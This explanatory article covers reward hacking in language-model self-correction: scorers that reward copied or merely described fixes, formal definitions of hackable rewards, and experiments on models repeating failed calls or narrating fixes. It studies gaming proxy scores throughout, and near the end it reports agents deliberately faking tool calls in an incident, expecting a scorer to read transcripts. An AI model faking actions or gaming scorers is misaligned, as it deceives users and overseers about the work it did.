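# Reward hacking in self-correction: when a model is scored for copying or describing a fix instead of making one

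## Correction prompts, scorers and reward hacking

In a correction prompt, a user, or a program acting for the user, shows a large language model its earlier output, usually with an error message or a critique, and asks for something better. Researchers call the model's revision of its own work self-correction. Requests for revision are common. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *RefineBench* that about one in ten of 159,134 real ChatGPT queries contained a request for some kind of revision.

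A revised command, program or tool call is useful only if it runs and does the right thing, but some scoring methods don't check this. Some count the words that the revision shares with a reference answer. Others use a grade from a model, possibly the same model that wrote the revision. Under such a score, text that repeats the prompt or describes the fix in prose can score higher than a working command. Reward hacking is the general term for raising a score without achieving what the score is meant to measure.

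Take an invented example. A user asks a model to "count lines containing error in app.log", where app.log is a log file. The scorer holds a correct answer that the model never sees, `grep -c error app.log`, which finds the lines that contain "error" and prints how many there are. The model's first attempt is `wc -l app.log`. It runs, but it counts every line in the file. After a correction prompt, the model might produce any of these:

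| | Output | Runs? | Right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | `wc -l app.log` | yes | no |
| B | `count lines containing error in app.log` | no | no |
| C | `I should run grep with -c to count error lines in app.log` | no | no |
| D | `awk '/error/{n++} END{print n+0}' app.log` | yes | yes |

Suppose the log has 200 lines and 7 of them contain "error". The repeated first attempt (A) reports 200 again. The copied request (B) fails in a shell, because the shell treats the first word, "count", as the name of a program and finds no such program. The description (C) fails in the same way at the word "I", although it names the right tool and option and a person could turn it into a command in seconds. Only the `awk` command (D) works. It adds one to a counter for each matching line and prints the counter at the end, and the `+0` makes it print 0 instead of an empty line when nothing matches.

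No published experiment seems to cover every step of a case like this, from the correction prompt to the score to selection or training. The evidence for each step comes from separate studies.

### The correction loop

The 2024 survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues) divides self-correction into an initial response, feedback on it, and a refined response. *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (Pan, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) describes the same process as three functions: a language model maps a task x to an output y, a critic maps (x, y) to feedback c, and a refiner maps (x, y, c) to a new output. One model can fill all three roles, and some systems skip the critic and just ask for a revision. A correction loop repeats the cycle until the output passes or a budget runs out.

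*Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the next draft as depending on the task, the current draft, the latest feedback, and any earlier drafts and feedback still in the conversation. A loop that keeps its history therefore gives the model more text to copy on each pass, including the request and every failed attempt and critique.

The feedback can come from the model itself, from a different model, or from running the output and showing the model the result. According to Kamoi and colleagues, the hope behind using the model's own feedback is that recognizing an error is easier than avoiding one. Execution is usually the most reliable of these sources when a program crashes, but it helps less with the log file. `wc -l app.log` exits normally and prints a number, so there is no error message to show the model. Only someone who knows that the count should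 be 7, or who notices that 200 is the length of the whole file, can spot the mistake from the result.

Feedback also differs in form. According to Pan and colleagues, a single number is easy to use for ranking outputs or for training but gives the model little information about what to repair, whereas a written critique can identify the fault.

### Four kinds of scorer

Feedback goes to the model, while a score goes to the process that selects outputs or trains on them. The same source may supply both. Four kinds of scorer matter here.

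A word-overlap scorer measures lexical overlap, the proportion of words or word sequences that the output shares with a comparison text, usually the hidden correct answer. BLEU, a formula from machine translation, is a well-known example. An execution check runs the output and checks the result. A judging model reads the output, sometimes alongside the task or a correct answer, and returns a verdict. A self-grade is a verdict from the model that wrote the output, so a misunderstanding that led the model to write a bad command may also lead it to grade that command well.

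*LLM-Supported Natural Language to Bash Translation* (Westenfelder, Hemberg and colleagues, 2025) compared several of these scorers on tasks very close to the running example. It measured how well each scorer distinguished 300 pairs of shell commands that accomplish the same task from 300 pairs that do not.

| Scorer | Equivalent pairs recognized | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU (word overlap) | 39% | 69% |
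| GPT-4 reading the commands | 51% | 76% |
| Execution, outputs compared by word frequencies | 65% | 82% |
| Execution, outputs judged by GPT-4 | 91% | 95% |

The misses occur because comparing text is a poor way to tell whether two commands do the same thing. As Westenfelder and colleagues point out, `awk` and `sed` can do identical text processing in quite different syntax, and changing one option in a command can change its result completely. Even the outputs of two good commands may not match as text. For a directory's disk usage, one command may print a raw figure and another a rounded, human-readable one, which is why a judging model helped once it was given the outputs.

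These figures are a better measure of rejected good answers than of accepted bad ones. To build the non-equivalent pairs, the researchers shifted one column of the dataset by ten places, so most of those pairs combined a command with the answer to an unrelated task. Near misses such as `wc -l` for `grep -c` were presumably rare, and every item was a command rather than a description of one.

Execution checks also have weaknesses. The hidden answer may be wrong, or the test environment may lack a file that the command needs. Westenfelder and colleagues found errors in 102 of the 224 entries of an earlier execution-based benchmark. Someone also has to decide which part of the output to run. The models in their study often added formatting or explanation around a command despite an instruction not to, and this counted as a failure. When the researchers extracted and ran only the first code block,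 the accuracy of one small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, rose from 26% to 58%. Extraction doesn't help with output C, because it contains no command.

### Proxy scores, Goodhart's law and the formal definition

All of these scores are proxies, measurable stand-ins for what the designer wants. The usual warning about proxies is Goodhart's law. In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed, while writing on monetary policy, that a pattern found in past data tends to break down once someone uses it as a means of control. The more familiar wording, that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure, came later. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits this wording to Keith Hoskin and its popularity to Marilyn Strathern.

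*Embedded Agency*, a 2019 overview of problems in the theory of agents, draws on a list by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant of four ways the regularity can break, two of which fit word overlap well. In the regressional case, proxy and goal are imperfectly correlated, so picking the highest scorer partly picks noise. The overview's example is choosing basketball players by height alone. In the extremal case, optimization pushes outside the range where the correlation held. Among genuine attempts at a command, those that share more words with the right answer are probably right more often, but a sentence about the command lies outside that range.

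In machine learning, the same problem is called reward hacking. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (Rogero, 2026), describes it as an unexpected and undesirable strategy that scores highly without being the intended behavior. In a well-known early case, a boat in a racing game circled to collect bonus items instead of finishing the course. Reward hacking usually occurs in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, but Rogero argues that it can also occur in other kinds of training. For example, image models trained on labelled chest scans learned to recognize which hospital a scan came from, because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals, and did much worse on scans from elsewhere.

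Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned the idea into a formal definition. It concerns policies, where a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions; for a language model, the actions are the outputs it might give to a prompt. Write J(π) for the average reward that policy π earns. A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable if there are two available policies, π and π′, such that

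J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

A proxy reward is hackable if some change of policy raises it while lowering the true reward. Otherwise, it is unhackable.

Their illustration is a cleaning robot in a house with three equally important rooms. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen, no change in which rooms the robot cleans can raise the proxy and lower the true reward. If the proxy rewards only the attic, switching from cleaning the other two rooms to cleaning just the attic raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Leaving something out of a reward is therefore sometimes harmless, but it is not obvious in advance when.

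Skalse and colleagues' main result is the stricter one that, when policies can choose actions at random, a pair of rewards is provably unhackable only if the two rank all policies identically or one is constant. This is because a policy's average reward is the sum of each action's reward weighted by how often the policy takes that action. If two such sums differ by more than a shift and a positive rescaling, they rank some pair of policies differently.

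In the log file example, giving partial credit for one kind of failure but not another is enough to make the scorer hackable. Suppose the true reward is 1 for the `awk` command and 0 for everything else. The scorer also gives the `awk` command 1, but it gives the description 0.5 for naming the right tool and the other two outputs 0, so it still ranks the best output highest. A model that produces the `awk` command 40% of the time and otherwise repeats its first attempt averages 0.4 on both the true reward and the proxy. A model that always describes the fix averages 0.5 on the proxy but never produces a working command. If each model had to give the same one of the four outputs every time, the scorer would not be hackable. This is consistent with a further result in the paper, that some non-trivial unhackable pair exists for any finite set of policies. But language models normally sample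 their outputs, so the case where outputs vary is the relevant one.

A proxy is hackable if a model could raise its proxy score while lowering the true reward, whether or not a given model does so. Skalse and colleagues call their definitions conservative. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) objects that almost every useful proxy counts as hackable under them, and argues that a better definition would also specify how low the true reward must fall. Whether a copied or described correction counts as reward hacking also depends on whether anything selects or trains for the score.

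### What self-correction achieves

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that models struggled to fix their reasoning without external feedback and sometimes made it worse. Kamoi and colleagues then reviewed the field and found no reliable demonstration that prompting a model for feedback on its own answers improved them on general tasks. Some apparent successes had used the correct answers to guide the revision or had started from needlessly weak first attempts. Models did correct themselves when they had reliable external feedback or large-scale fine-tuning. For example, after the training described in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a model scored 4.4 percentage points higher on its second attempt at a mathematics benchmark than on its first, and the share of correct answers it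 spoiled in revision fell from 15.8% to 1.4%.

Work since 2025 has mostly refined that account by separating finding an error from repairing it. On 1,000 hard problems, Lee and colleagues saw almost no improvement when models revised their answers without help. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points over five turns, and DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1. Most large models exceeded 90% when they were told which checklist items they had failed, and Claude Opus 4.1 reached 98.4%.

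Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, studied the same gap differently, by planting identical errors either in the model's own answer or in the user's message. Fourteen models without special training in reasoning were on average 64.5% less successful at correcting the error when it was in their own answer. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the difference. The effect looks much smaller for natural mistakes, since models caught only 4% to 11% of their own uncorrected errors when these were presented again in a user's message.

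Whether self-correction helps also depends on the task. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) found that all five models tested improved without outside help on logical satisfiability puzzles, where a proposed solution is easy to check by reading. Mistral Large went from 35% to 65%, and the strongest model, which had little room to improve, went from 97% to 100%. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026), which worked mostly with models from 2024 and early 2025, found that second passes were hardly distinguishable from sampling a new answer on multiple-choice mathematics questions and harmful on film-review ratings. Stav and colleagues did not test code generation, but shell commands probably fall somewhere between these cases, because a model can check an option against what it knows of `grep` but not against a log file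 it has not seen.

A single accuracy figure can hide both the benefit and the damage. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tracked 29 open-weight models and split the change in accuracy into two parts:

change = (1 − initial accuracy) × recovery rate − initial accuracy × harm rate

The recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and the harm rate is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. On grade-school mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B started at 17.4% accuracy, corrected 35.0% of its errors and changed 19.1% of its correct answers to wrong ones, which raised its accuracy by 25.5 points. With the same two rates, a model that started above roughly 65% would lose accuracy by revising. Zhang found that revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 settings on a reading-comprehension test, 10 of 28 on the mathematics test and 9 of 26 on a test of causal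 inference.

The strongest current models have largely closed the gap when the feedback is good. Jiang and colleagues gave 19 models writing tasks with exact constraints, such as a required word count, and after each draft a program listed every remaining violation. Within eight revisions, GPT-5.6 Sol satisfied all constraints in 99.8% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 99.0%. The weakest model, Qwen3 1.7B, did so in 17.4%. Between these extremes, size was a poor predictor of success, with Llama 3.1 8B reaching 75.8% and Qwen3 32B reaching 56.0%. Depending on the type of constraint, between 79% and 90% of failed runs contained a draft byte-for-byte identical to an earlier one.

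## Why models repeat the text a correction prompt shows them

A correction prompt usually quotes the failed output, so in the log file example the model sees `wc -l app.log` again before its second attempt. Software that runs models as agents, which call tools over many steps, builds such prompts automatically by appending the failed call and the error message to a running transcript and asking the model to continue. The error message is meant to steer the model away from the failed call, but the model can also copy that call from the transcript.

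### Induction heads

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, basing the probability of each next token on everything in its context. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, components called attention heads carry information from earlier positions to the current one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines induction heads as attention heads that perform two operations, prefix matching and copying. In prefix matching, the head attends to the token that came after an earlier occurrence of the current token. In copying, it raises the probability of that token coming next. For example, if the context contains A followed by B, and the model has just written A, the head makes B more likely.

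Prefix matching takes two layers of the network. A head in an earlier layer marks each position with information about the token before it, and the induction head then compares the current token with those marks. Suppose the model starts its revision of the log file command with `wc`. In the failed attempt, `-l` is marked as following `wc`, so the induction head attends to that position and makes `-l` more likely as the next token. Once the model has written `-l`, the same operation makes `app.log` more likely, so one copied token can lead the model to copy the whole command.

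A model can copy earlier text even if that text is wrong or meaningless. A standard test for induction heads shows a model the same sequence of random tokens twice. Because the tokens are random, the model can predict the second half only by copying the first. In *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), ordinary transformers had 13 to 15 heads that passed a threshold on this test. Copying is also often right. The correct command for the log file still needs the name `app.log`, which the model has to take from the request or from its own failed attempt.

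### Corrective gain

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured how a recorded failure changes the probability of the action that failed. Let C be the context before the attempt and a the action that fails, and write C + a + error for the same context with the action and its error message appended. The corrective gain is

G = log P(a | C) − log P(a | C + a + error),

where P(a | C) is the probability that the model, given C, writes exactly a. If feedback works as intended, the action becomes less likely after the failure and G is positive. A negative G means that recording the failure made a repeat more likely. The logarithms are natural, so the unit is the nat, and a change of one nat multiplies or divides a probability by about 2.7.

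Appending the failure puts the words of the action into the context, and it also tells the model that the action failed. Gumaan separated these effects with another version of the context, in which a neutral message takes the place of the error. The neutral message acknowledges the call without reporting success or failure. This gives two differences:

copying term = log P(a | C + a + neutral) − log P(a | C)

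meaning term = log P(a | C + a + error) − log P(a | C + a + neutral)

In their sum, the neutral context cancels out and leaves log P(a | C + a + error) − log P(a | C), which is −G. Therefore

−G = copying term + meaning term.

A model can understand a critique and still become more likely to repeat itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability of `wc -l app.log` is 0.10 before any attempt, 0.40 after an attempt and a neutral message, and 0.30 after an attempt and a critique. The copying term is log(0.40/0.10), about 1.39, and the meaning term is log(0.30/0.40), about −0.29. The critique lowers the probability compared with the neutral message, but G is about −1.10, and the model is still three times as likely to write the bad command as it was before the attempt.

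### How strongly small models repeat a failed call

Gumaan tested six instruction-tuned models from four families, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. The main setting was a simulated office with twelve tools for tasks such as finding contacts, writing files and scheduling meetings. Each failing call was a correct call with one typical mistake added, such as `find_contacts` for `find_contact`, a missing argument or a date in the wrong format, so every model faced the same mistakes. If Gumaan had collected each model's own mistakes, the larger models' mistakes would have been rarer and harder, and comparing models by size would have meant little.

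The other setting was program repair on MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises. Gumaan put one bug in a correct program, ran the program against the exercise's tests and gave the model the interpreter's real output. He tested only three of the models this way, none with more than half a billion parameters.

Corrective gain was negative for every model in both settings. For tool calls it averaged −17.38 nats per call, or about −1.03 nats per token, so recording the failure multiplied the probability of each token in the call by about 2.8 on average. For programs, which are several times longer, the total was −73.55 nats, but the figure per token was again close to −1. Each model had a negative gain on at least 90% of the tool-call items, so the tool-call average is not due to a few extreme cases.

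Gumaan also reported two measures that are closer to behavior. The first compares the failed call with the correct call and two other wrong ones. The failed call's share of the four calls' combined probability rose from 0.06 before the failure to 0.54 after it. The second uses greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the most probable next token. It reproduced the failed call exactly on 19% of items after the failure and on none before it. The 19% is an average, and the rate varied widely between models. The three SmolLM2 models repeated the call on 27% to 43% of items, Qwen2.5-0.5B on 3%, and Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B on none. Those last two models also had a clearly negative corrective gain, but the failed call's probability did not rise enough for greedy decoding to reproduce it exactly.

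The copying term accounted for 83% of the effect on tool calls. The meaning term was small and had the wrong sign, so the error message made a repeat slightly more likely. Gumaan suggests this is because an error message names the tool and the argument again. In program repair, the meaning term had the right sign, which suggests these models made some use of Python's error output, but the copying term was typically about 61 times as large.

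Showing the model its failed call also made the correct call more likely, by 4.30 nats on average. This would be expected if copying raises the probability of anything that resembles the context, since the correct call often differs from the failed one in a single argument. But the failed call gained far more, so the balance between the two still moved 13.12 nats toward the failed call. In another check, the transcript recorded the failure of a different wrong call for the same step. The call that Gumaan was scoring was then 13.71 nats less likely than when the transcript contained its own failure. Most of the effect therefore depends on the particular string and not on the presence of a failure.

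Gumaan measured probabilities and did not examine the models' internals. Induction heads are a likely explanation for the copying term, but the term includes every effect of having the call in the context. A model might also treat an earlier call as a sign of what calls in this conversation should look like.

### Changing what the correction prompt contains

If models repeat a failed call because the prompt quotes it, removing the call should help much more than rewriting the error message. Gumaan compared several versions of the prompt on the same failures. In the table below, a negative number means the model was less likely to repeat the failed call than with the standard prompt.

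| Change to the standard prompt | Change in log-probability of the failed call |
|---|---|
| Error message cut to a bare category | −0.28 (may be zero) |
| Error message expanded with a hint | −0.20 (may be zero) |
| Instruction not to repeat failed calls | +0.07 (may be zero) |
| Error message quotes the failed call again | +0.71 |
| Same call fails twice | +3.33 |
| Same call fails three times | +4.03 |
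| Description of the failure replaces the call | −13.22 |

The expanded message named the argument the model should have used, but this made no measurable difference to the probability of a repeat. The "do not repeat" instruction may have failed simply because it left the quoted call in the context. Gumaan connects the failure with earlier findings that naming something in a prompt can make a model more likely to produce it, even when the prompt forbids it, but this instruction only mentioned calls that had already failed and did not name any of them.

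Replacing the call with a description removed 76% of the effect. For the log file, such a description might read "attempt 1 failed: it counted every line, not just the matching ones", with no mention of `wc -l app.log`. A note saying only that attempt 1 had failed reduced repetition at least as much, by 18.62 nats compared with 16.37 for the full description on the same models. In program repair, the description also turned the corrective gain positive.

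Another remedy bans the failed string during decoding and leaves the prompt unchanged. Once the model has written all but the last token of a failed call, the software sets that token's probability to zero. It waits until the last token because blocking the first, though simpler, would also rule out any correct call that begins with the same token.

Gumaan let Qwen2.5-0.5B work freely on 24 office tasks, with greedy decoding and up to six steps per task, to see what happens when a model makes its own mistakes.

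| What happens after a failure | Tasks solved | Failed actions that repeat an earlier one | Runs ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt quotes the failed call | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| Same, with "do not repeat" | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Description replaces the call | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Prompt quotes the call, decoder bans it | 42% | 8% | 12% |
| Description and ban together | 33% | 7% | 4% |
| Clean restart: failed attempt deleted | 33% | 80% | 67% |

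The clean restart repeated most, even though it removes the harmful string completely. Its 80% is close to the maximum that six steps allow, because a run of five identical failures contains four repeats. Deleting the failed attempt restores the context that produced it, and greedy decoding always gives the same output for the same context. In the log file example, a clean restart would return the model to the request that first led it to `wc -l app.log`. Gumaan concludes that the new context has to differ from the old one by something other than the failed action. Random sampling would also break the loop.

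Neither the description nor the ban increased the number of solved tasks. One reason is that this model wrote prose in 18% of its actions where the software expected a call, and removing repeated calls cannot fix those. The "do not repeat" instruction raised the number of solved tasks from 10 to 14, although its effect on repetition was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Gumaan does not claim to know what caused the increase.

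Banning one string can also lead a model to copy another. On one task, the model wrote the same faulty file-writing call five times in a row. Under the ban, it kept that call and added pieces of the error message as an extra argument. Each attempt was new, but none worked. In an early version of the experiment, the prompt showed the required format in a short dialogue, and models copied the speaker label "you:" into their replies, which the software rejected. Such copying makes a call useless, though a scorer that counts shared words may still give it credit.

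### Repairing compared with starting again

Before Gumaan's experiment, Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, had recommended clearing the context before every retry. Yang's argument rests on a simple probability model. The first attempt succeeds with probability p₀, and each later attempt, made with a failure in the context, succeeds with a lower probability p₁. The chance of success within K attempts is then

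p₀ + (1 − p₀)[1 − (1 − p₁)^(K−1)].

Yang applied this to a coding agent tested on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. The agent solved 76.1% of the problems on its first attempt and 81.2% within three. Three independent attempts at 76.1% each would have reached 98.6%. To match the actual figure, p₁, the chance that each retry succeeds, must be 11.3%, which Yang converts to a per-step error rate 7.1 times that of the first attempt.

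This is weak evidence about the effect of the context. The model has one free parameter and Yang fitted it to one number, so a good fit was guaranteed. The issues left over after a failed first attempt are also harder than average, which would lower later success rates even with a clean context. Yang's own data suggest this. Another agent, which started afresh each time, solved 49.5% of its problems within five attempts, compared with the 86.7% expected if attempts were independent. Yang attributes that gap to task difficulty, which could also explain much of the first gap.

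Comparing different kinds of retry on the same tasks avoids the problem. Verma (2026) did this in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, using Qwen2.5-Coder models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on the 378 exercises of MBPP+, a version of MBPP with more tests. After a failed first attempt, each model had up to eight retries. In blind resampling, it received the original task again with no mention of the failure. The other conditions showed it the failed program, either with only a notice that it was wrong, as a placebo, or with the test results. The last condition also asked for a written diagnosis before the new program.

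| Exercises solved | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt only | 56.6% | 59.8% | 70.9% |
| Blind resampling | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Failed program and bare notice | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Failed program and test results | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| Test results and written diagnosis | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

At 1.5B, the extra attempts can account for the whole gain from retrying with test results. Retrying with test results adds 12.2 points over no retry, while blind resampling adds 18.3. The difference between real test results and the bare notice was not statistically significant at any model size.

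Verma attributes the disadvantage of repair to anchoring, the tendency to make small edits to a program instead of reconsidering it. When the prompt contained the failed program, 33% to 68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% under blind resampling. Adding two solved examples from other tasks had no detectable effect, so prompt length was not the cause.

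At 7B the differences between conditions were not statistically significant. The written diagnosis scored highest, but it used 2.5 times as many output tokens as blind resampling. The larger model still stayed close to its failed program, but that program was usually a better starting point. DeepSeek-Coder models showed the same pattern. Seeing the failed program with a bare notice lowered scores relative to blind resampling by 13.8 points at 1.3B and 4.5 points at 6.7B. Across the six configurations, the penalty was smaller when the first-attempt score was higher (a correlation of 0.96), although six is a small sample for a general rule.

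Blind resampling resembles the clean restart that did so badly in Gumaan's experiment, except that Verma's retries used a temperature of 0.8. At that temperature the choice of each token is partly random, so the same prompt could produce different programs. When Verma first tried greedy retries, the model returned an identical program every time.

İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, tested even smaller models (0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters) on harder cases. The sample was 290 pairs of a model and a Python task in which all eight of the model's earlier attempts had failed the basic tests. Each condition allowed four new attempts, again at temperature 0.8. The models solved 26 of the 290 with blind resampling and 8 when shown only the failed program. They again solved 26 when shown the program along with up to six test cases it had failed. They solved 15 when shown the same test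 cases without the program, and 11 when shown the program with generic reminders instead of test cases.

İşcan found a benefit from the content of the feedback, but Verma found none. The experiments differed in the difficulty of the tasks and in how much test evidence they showed, and either difference could explain the disagreement. İşcan's result also reversed in a separate sample of 60 pairs, so whether the content of feedback helps models of this size remains open. In both studies, showing a small model its failed program without saying what was wrong worked worse than asking again from scratch. Feedback did not beat blind resampling overall in either study for models of 3B parameters or fewer. The budgets were equal in number of attempts, but prompts that contain code take more compute to process.

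### Larger models

Gumaan tested only one model family, SmolLM2, at more than one size. In that family, the corrective gain for tool calls rose from −23.92 nats at 135 million parameters to −13.91 at 1.7 billion, and most of the improvement came from the copying term. A line through all six models reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out a single model can move that point to as low as 20 billion or as high as 79 billion, and Gumaan argues against using it as a forecast.

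The advantage of blind resampling seems to disappear in larger models. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) compared repair with resampling on the 164 Python problems of HumanEval, with five attempts per method. Resampling solved more problems with Llama 3.1 8B (79.9% against 76.8%). Repair solved more with Llama 3.3 70B (93.3% against 90.9%) and Llama 4 Scout (89.6% against 86.0%), and the two tied with Qwen3 32B. The gap at 70B is only four problems, and the methods also used different decoding settings, greedy for repair and a temperature of 0.8 for resampling. Still, repair with error messages raised all seven models in the study above their first-attempt scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash eventually fixed 73% of the problems it had first failed, and Llama 3.1 8B fixed 30%.

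A model's earlier mistakes can make its later answers less accurate, even if the model is large. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) asked models to keep a running sum over many turns and edited the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. This was true of larger models too, but not of models that reason at length before answering. The experiment concerns mistakes in general, so it shows that bad text in the context can mislead a large model, but not that the model copies it.

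For larger models, it also matters where in the conversation the failed text appears. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a wrong claim in a model's own reasoning and asked the model to check its work. In other conditions, they also repeated the claim word for word in a user message, a tool result or a block labelled as memory. On mathematics problems, repeating the claim in one of these places raised GPT-4o's rate of explicitly rejecting it from 40% to as much as 90%, and Claude Sonnet 4's from 53% to as much as 93%. The increase was statistically significant in 10 of 12 combinations of model and subject, each with 30 problems.

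This result may not conflict with Gumaan's finding that a second copy of a failed call makes a repeat more likely, because the two studies measured different outcomes. Chen and colleagues counted explicit rejections, and their models often reached the right final answer without mentioning the error. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) also found that large models often recover from errors planted in their reasoning. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B recovered about as well as QwQ 32B Preview, which was trained to reason at length. The errors still meaningfully reduced the accuracy of every model except DeepSeek-R1.

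None of these experiments measured corrective gain in a large model, so the figure of about one nat per token applies only to models of up to 1.7 billion parameters. When a larger model repeats its draft, as Jiang and colleagues found in most failed runs of their writing tasks, it could be copying. But it could also be deriving the same answer again from the same request, as in Gumaan's clean restart, or training could have taught it to leave its answers unchanged. Comparing the draft's probability with and without the earlier copy in the context would help separate these explanations.

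## Why models describe a correction instead of making it

A model can avoid repeating its failed command but write about the correction instead of producing a working command. This is narration, which is prose that describes, promises or reports an action in place of the output that would perform it. Output C in the log file example, `I should run grep with -c to count error lines in app.log`, is narration. In Gumaan's office tasks, a small model also sometimes wrote prose in place of tool calls.

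### Four forms of narration

Suppose a user tells the model that `wc -l app.log` counted every line and asks for a correction. The model could narrate the fix in any of these ways:

| Form | Example | Working command in the reply? |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation around code | "`wc -l` counts every line. Use `grep -c error app.log` instead." | yes, inside prose |
| Stated intention | "I'll run this again with a filter for error lines." | no |
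| Imitated tool call | `run_shell("grep -c error app.log")`, typed as ordinary text | yes, but nothing runs it |
| Report of a finished fix | "Fixed. It now counts only the lines with errors." | no |

An explanation around code is the easiest to repair, because software can extract the command and discard the rest, as Westenfelder and colleagues did.

A stated intention is a failure only if no action follows. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) drew this distinction in *When Agents Look the Same*, which compared 18 models on customer-service tasks that required tools. They gave a judging model five labels for how an agent's actions relate to what it announces. The agent may act as announced, call a different tool, call the right tool with different arguments, make a call that nothing in the conversation explains, or announce a call and never make it. The judge may use the last label, "Omission",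 only if the announced call is missing from the whole turn, since agents often reason for several steps before they act. The study was meant to find which models behave alike, so the labels only helped the judge rate similarity, and Yang and colleagues published no omission rate.

Agent software usually expects tool calls in a fixed format and treats everything else as text for the user, so an imitated call typed into that text does nothing, even if every argument is right. The model can also invent the tool's reply, which makes the text look like a record of work. Some agents have faked tool calls deliberately. In 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts from the incident. The agents expected a scorer to read their transcripts.

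A reader can't tell from the wording whether a model's report of a finished fix is true. To find out, someone has to compare the report with a record of what the model did.

### Household plans that made sense but could not run

Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) made an early measurement of the gap between a sensible description and a runnable action. In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, they gave OpenAI's GPT-3 and Codex one example of a task and its plan, then asked for plans for everyday household tasks such as making breakfast. The plans had to run in VirtualHome, a simulated home where a character can perform 42 basic actions, such as walking to a place or opening an object. The test covered 88 tasks in seven scenes.

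Huang and colleagues measured executability and correctness separately. A plan is executable if the simulator can parse every step and no step breaks the rules of the household, for example by taking milk from a closed fridge. It is correct if it accomplishes the task, which human raters judged. A plan can be executable without being correct, or correct without being executable. A program that makes the character wander around the house will run but is mostly useless, whereas instructions one person writes for another are probably correct, but the simulator can't run them.

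The plans from large models often made sense to people, but only 18% were executable. The models didn't have to write code, because the researchers' software converted fixed English phrases such as "walk to living room" into simulator commands. Some steps failed because they used words the simulator didn't know ("microwave the chocolate milk") or an ambiguous verb ("open TV" for "switch on TV"). Others had the wrong form, such as "I first walk to the bedroom" where the simulator needed "walk to" and a place. That step names the right action and a person could easily follow it, but it is a very mild form of narration.

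To make the plans run, Huang and colleagues translated each step into an allowed action. A second language model converted the planned step and all the allowed actions into vectors, lists of numbers that capture meaning. The software then picked the allowed action with the most similar vector, giving some weight to the probability the planning model had assigned to its step. It added this action to the prompt before asking for the next step, so that the rest of the plan built on actions the simulator could perform. The researchers also replaced the fixed example in the prompt with the known task most similar to the new one. Executability rose to 79%, but human raters found the plans somewhat less correct. Part of the loss may come from the translation, since the nearest allowed action can differ in meaning from the planned step.

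These were first attempts, with no correction prompt. Raman, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *CAPE*, added a correction prompt to the same kind of planner. When a step failed, their system sent the model the task, the steps so far and an error message, and asked for a corrective step. The message could be just "Task Failed", could include the failed action and its object, or could also include the condition that the action violated, such as the character needing a free hand. They tested 100 household tasks in seven scenes.

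| Method | Executable | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| No correction prompt | 72.5% | 38.2% |
| Other candidate steps tried, no error message | 76.4% | 38.9% |
| "Task Failed" | 97.6% | 41.1% |
| Failed action and object named | 97.9% | 42.2% |
| Violated condition stated | 98.3% | 42.6% |
| Violated condition stated, better choice of allowed action | 98.6% | 48.5% |
| Same, with three example corrections | 96.3% | 49.6% |
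| SayCan with perfect knowledge of possible actions | 100% | 28.9% |

Correction prompts eliminated almost all steps that could not run, and a bare error notice worked nearly as well as a full explanation. Trying other candidate steps without an error message helped much less, probably because the missing step was often a different action. For example, a sitting character must stand up before it can walk, so trying variants of "walk" does not help.

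But more than half of the plans were still wrong. SayCan, an earlier planner that considers only actions possible at the moment, produced plans that always ran but were correct less often than any others in the table. The correctness figures are also rather noisy. Agreement between raters ranged from 0.33 to 0.51 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so a difference of one or two points in correctness means little.

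The software still translated whatever the model wrote into an allowed action, so the executability figures for the correction prompts don't show that the model stopped narrating. A corrective step written as "I should stand up first" could have counted as a success, although a shell would have rejected a similar sentence about `grep`.

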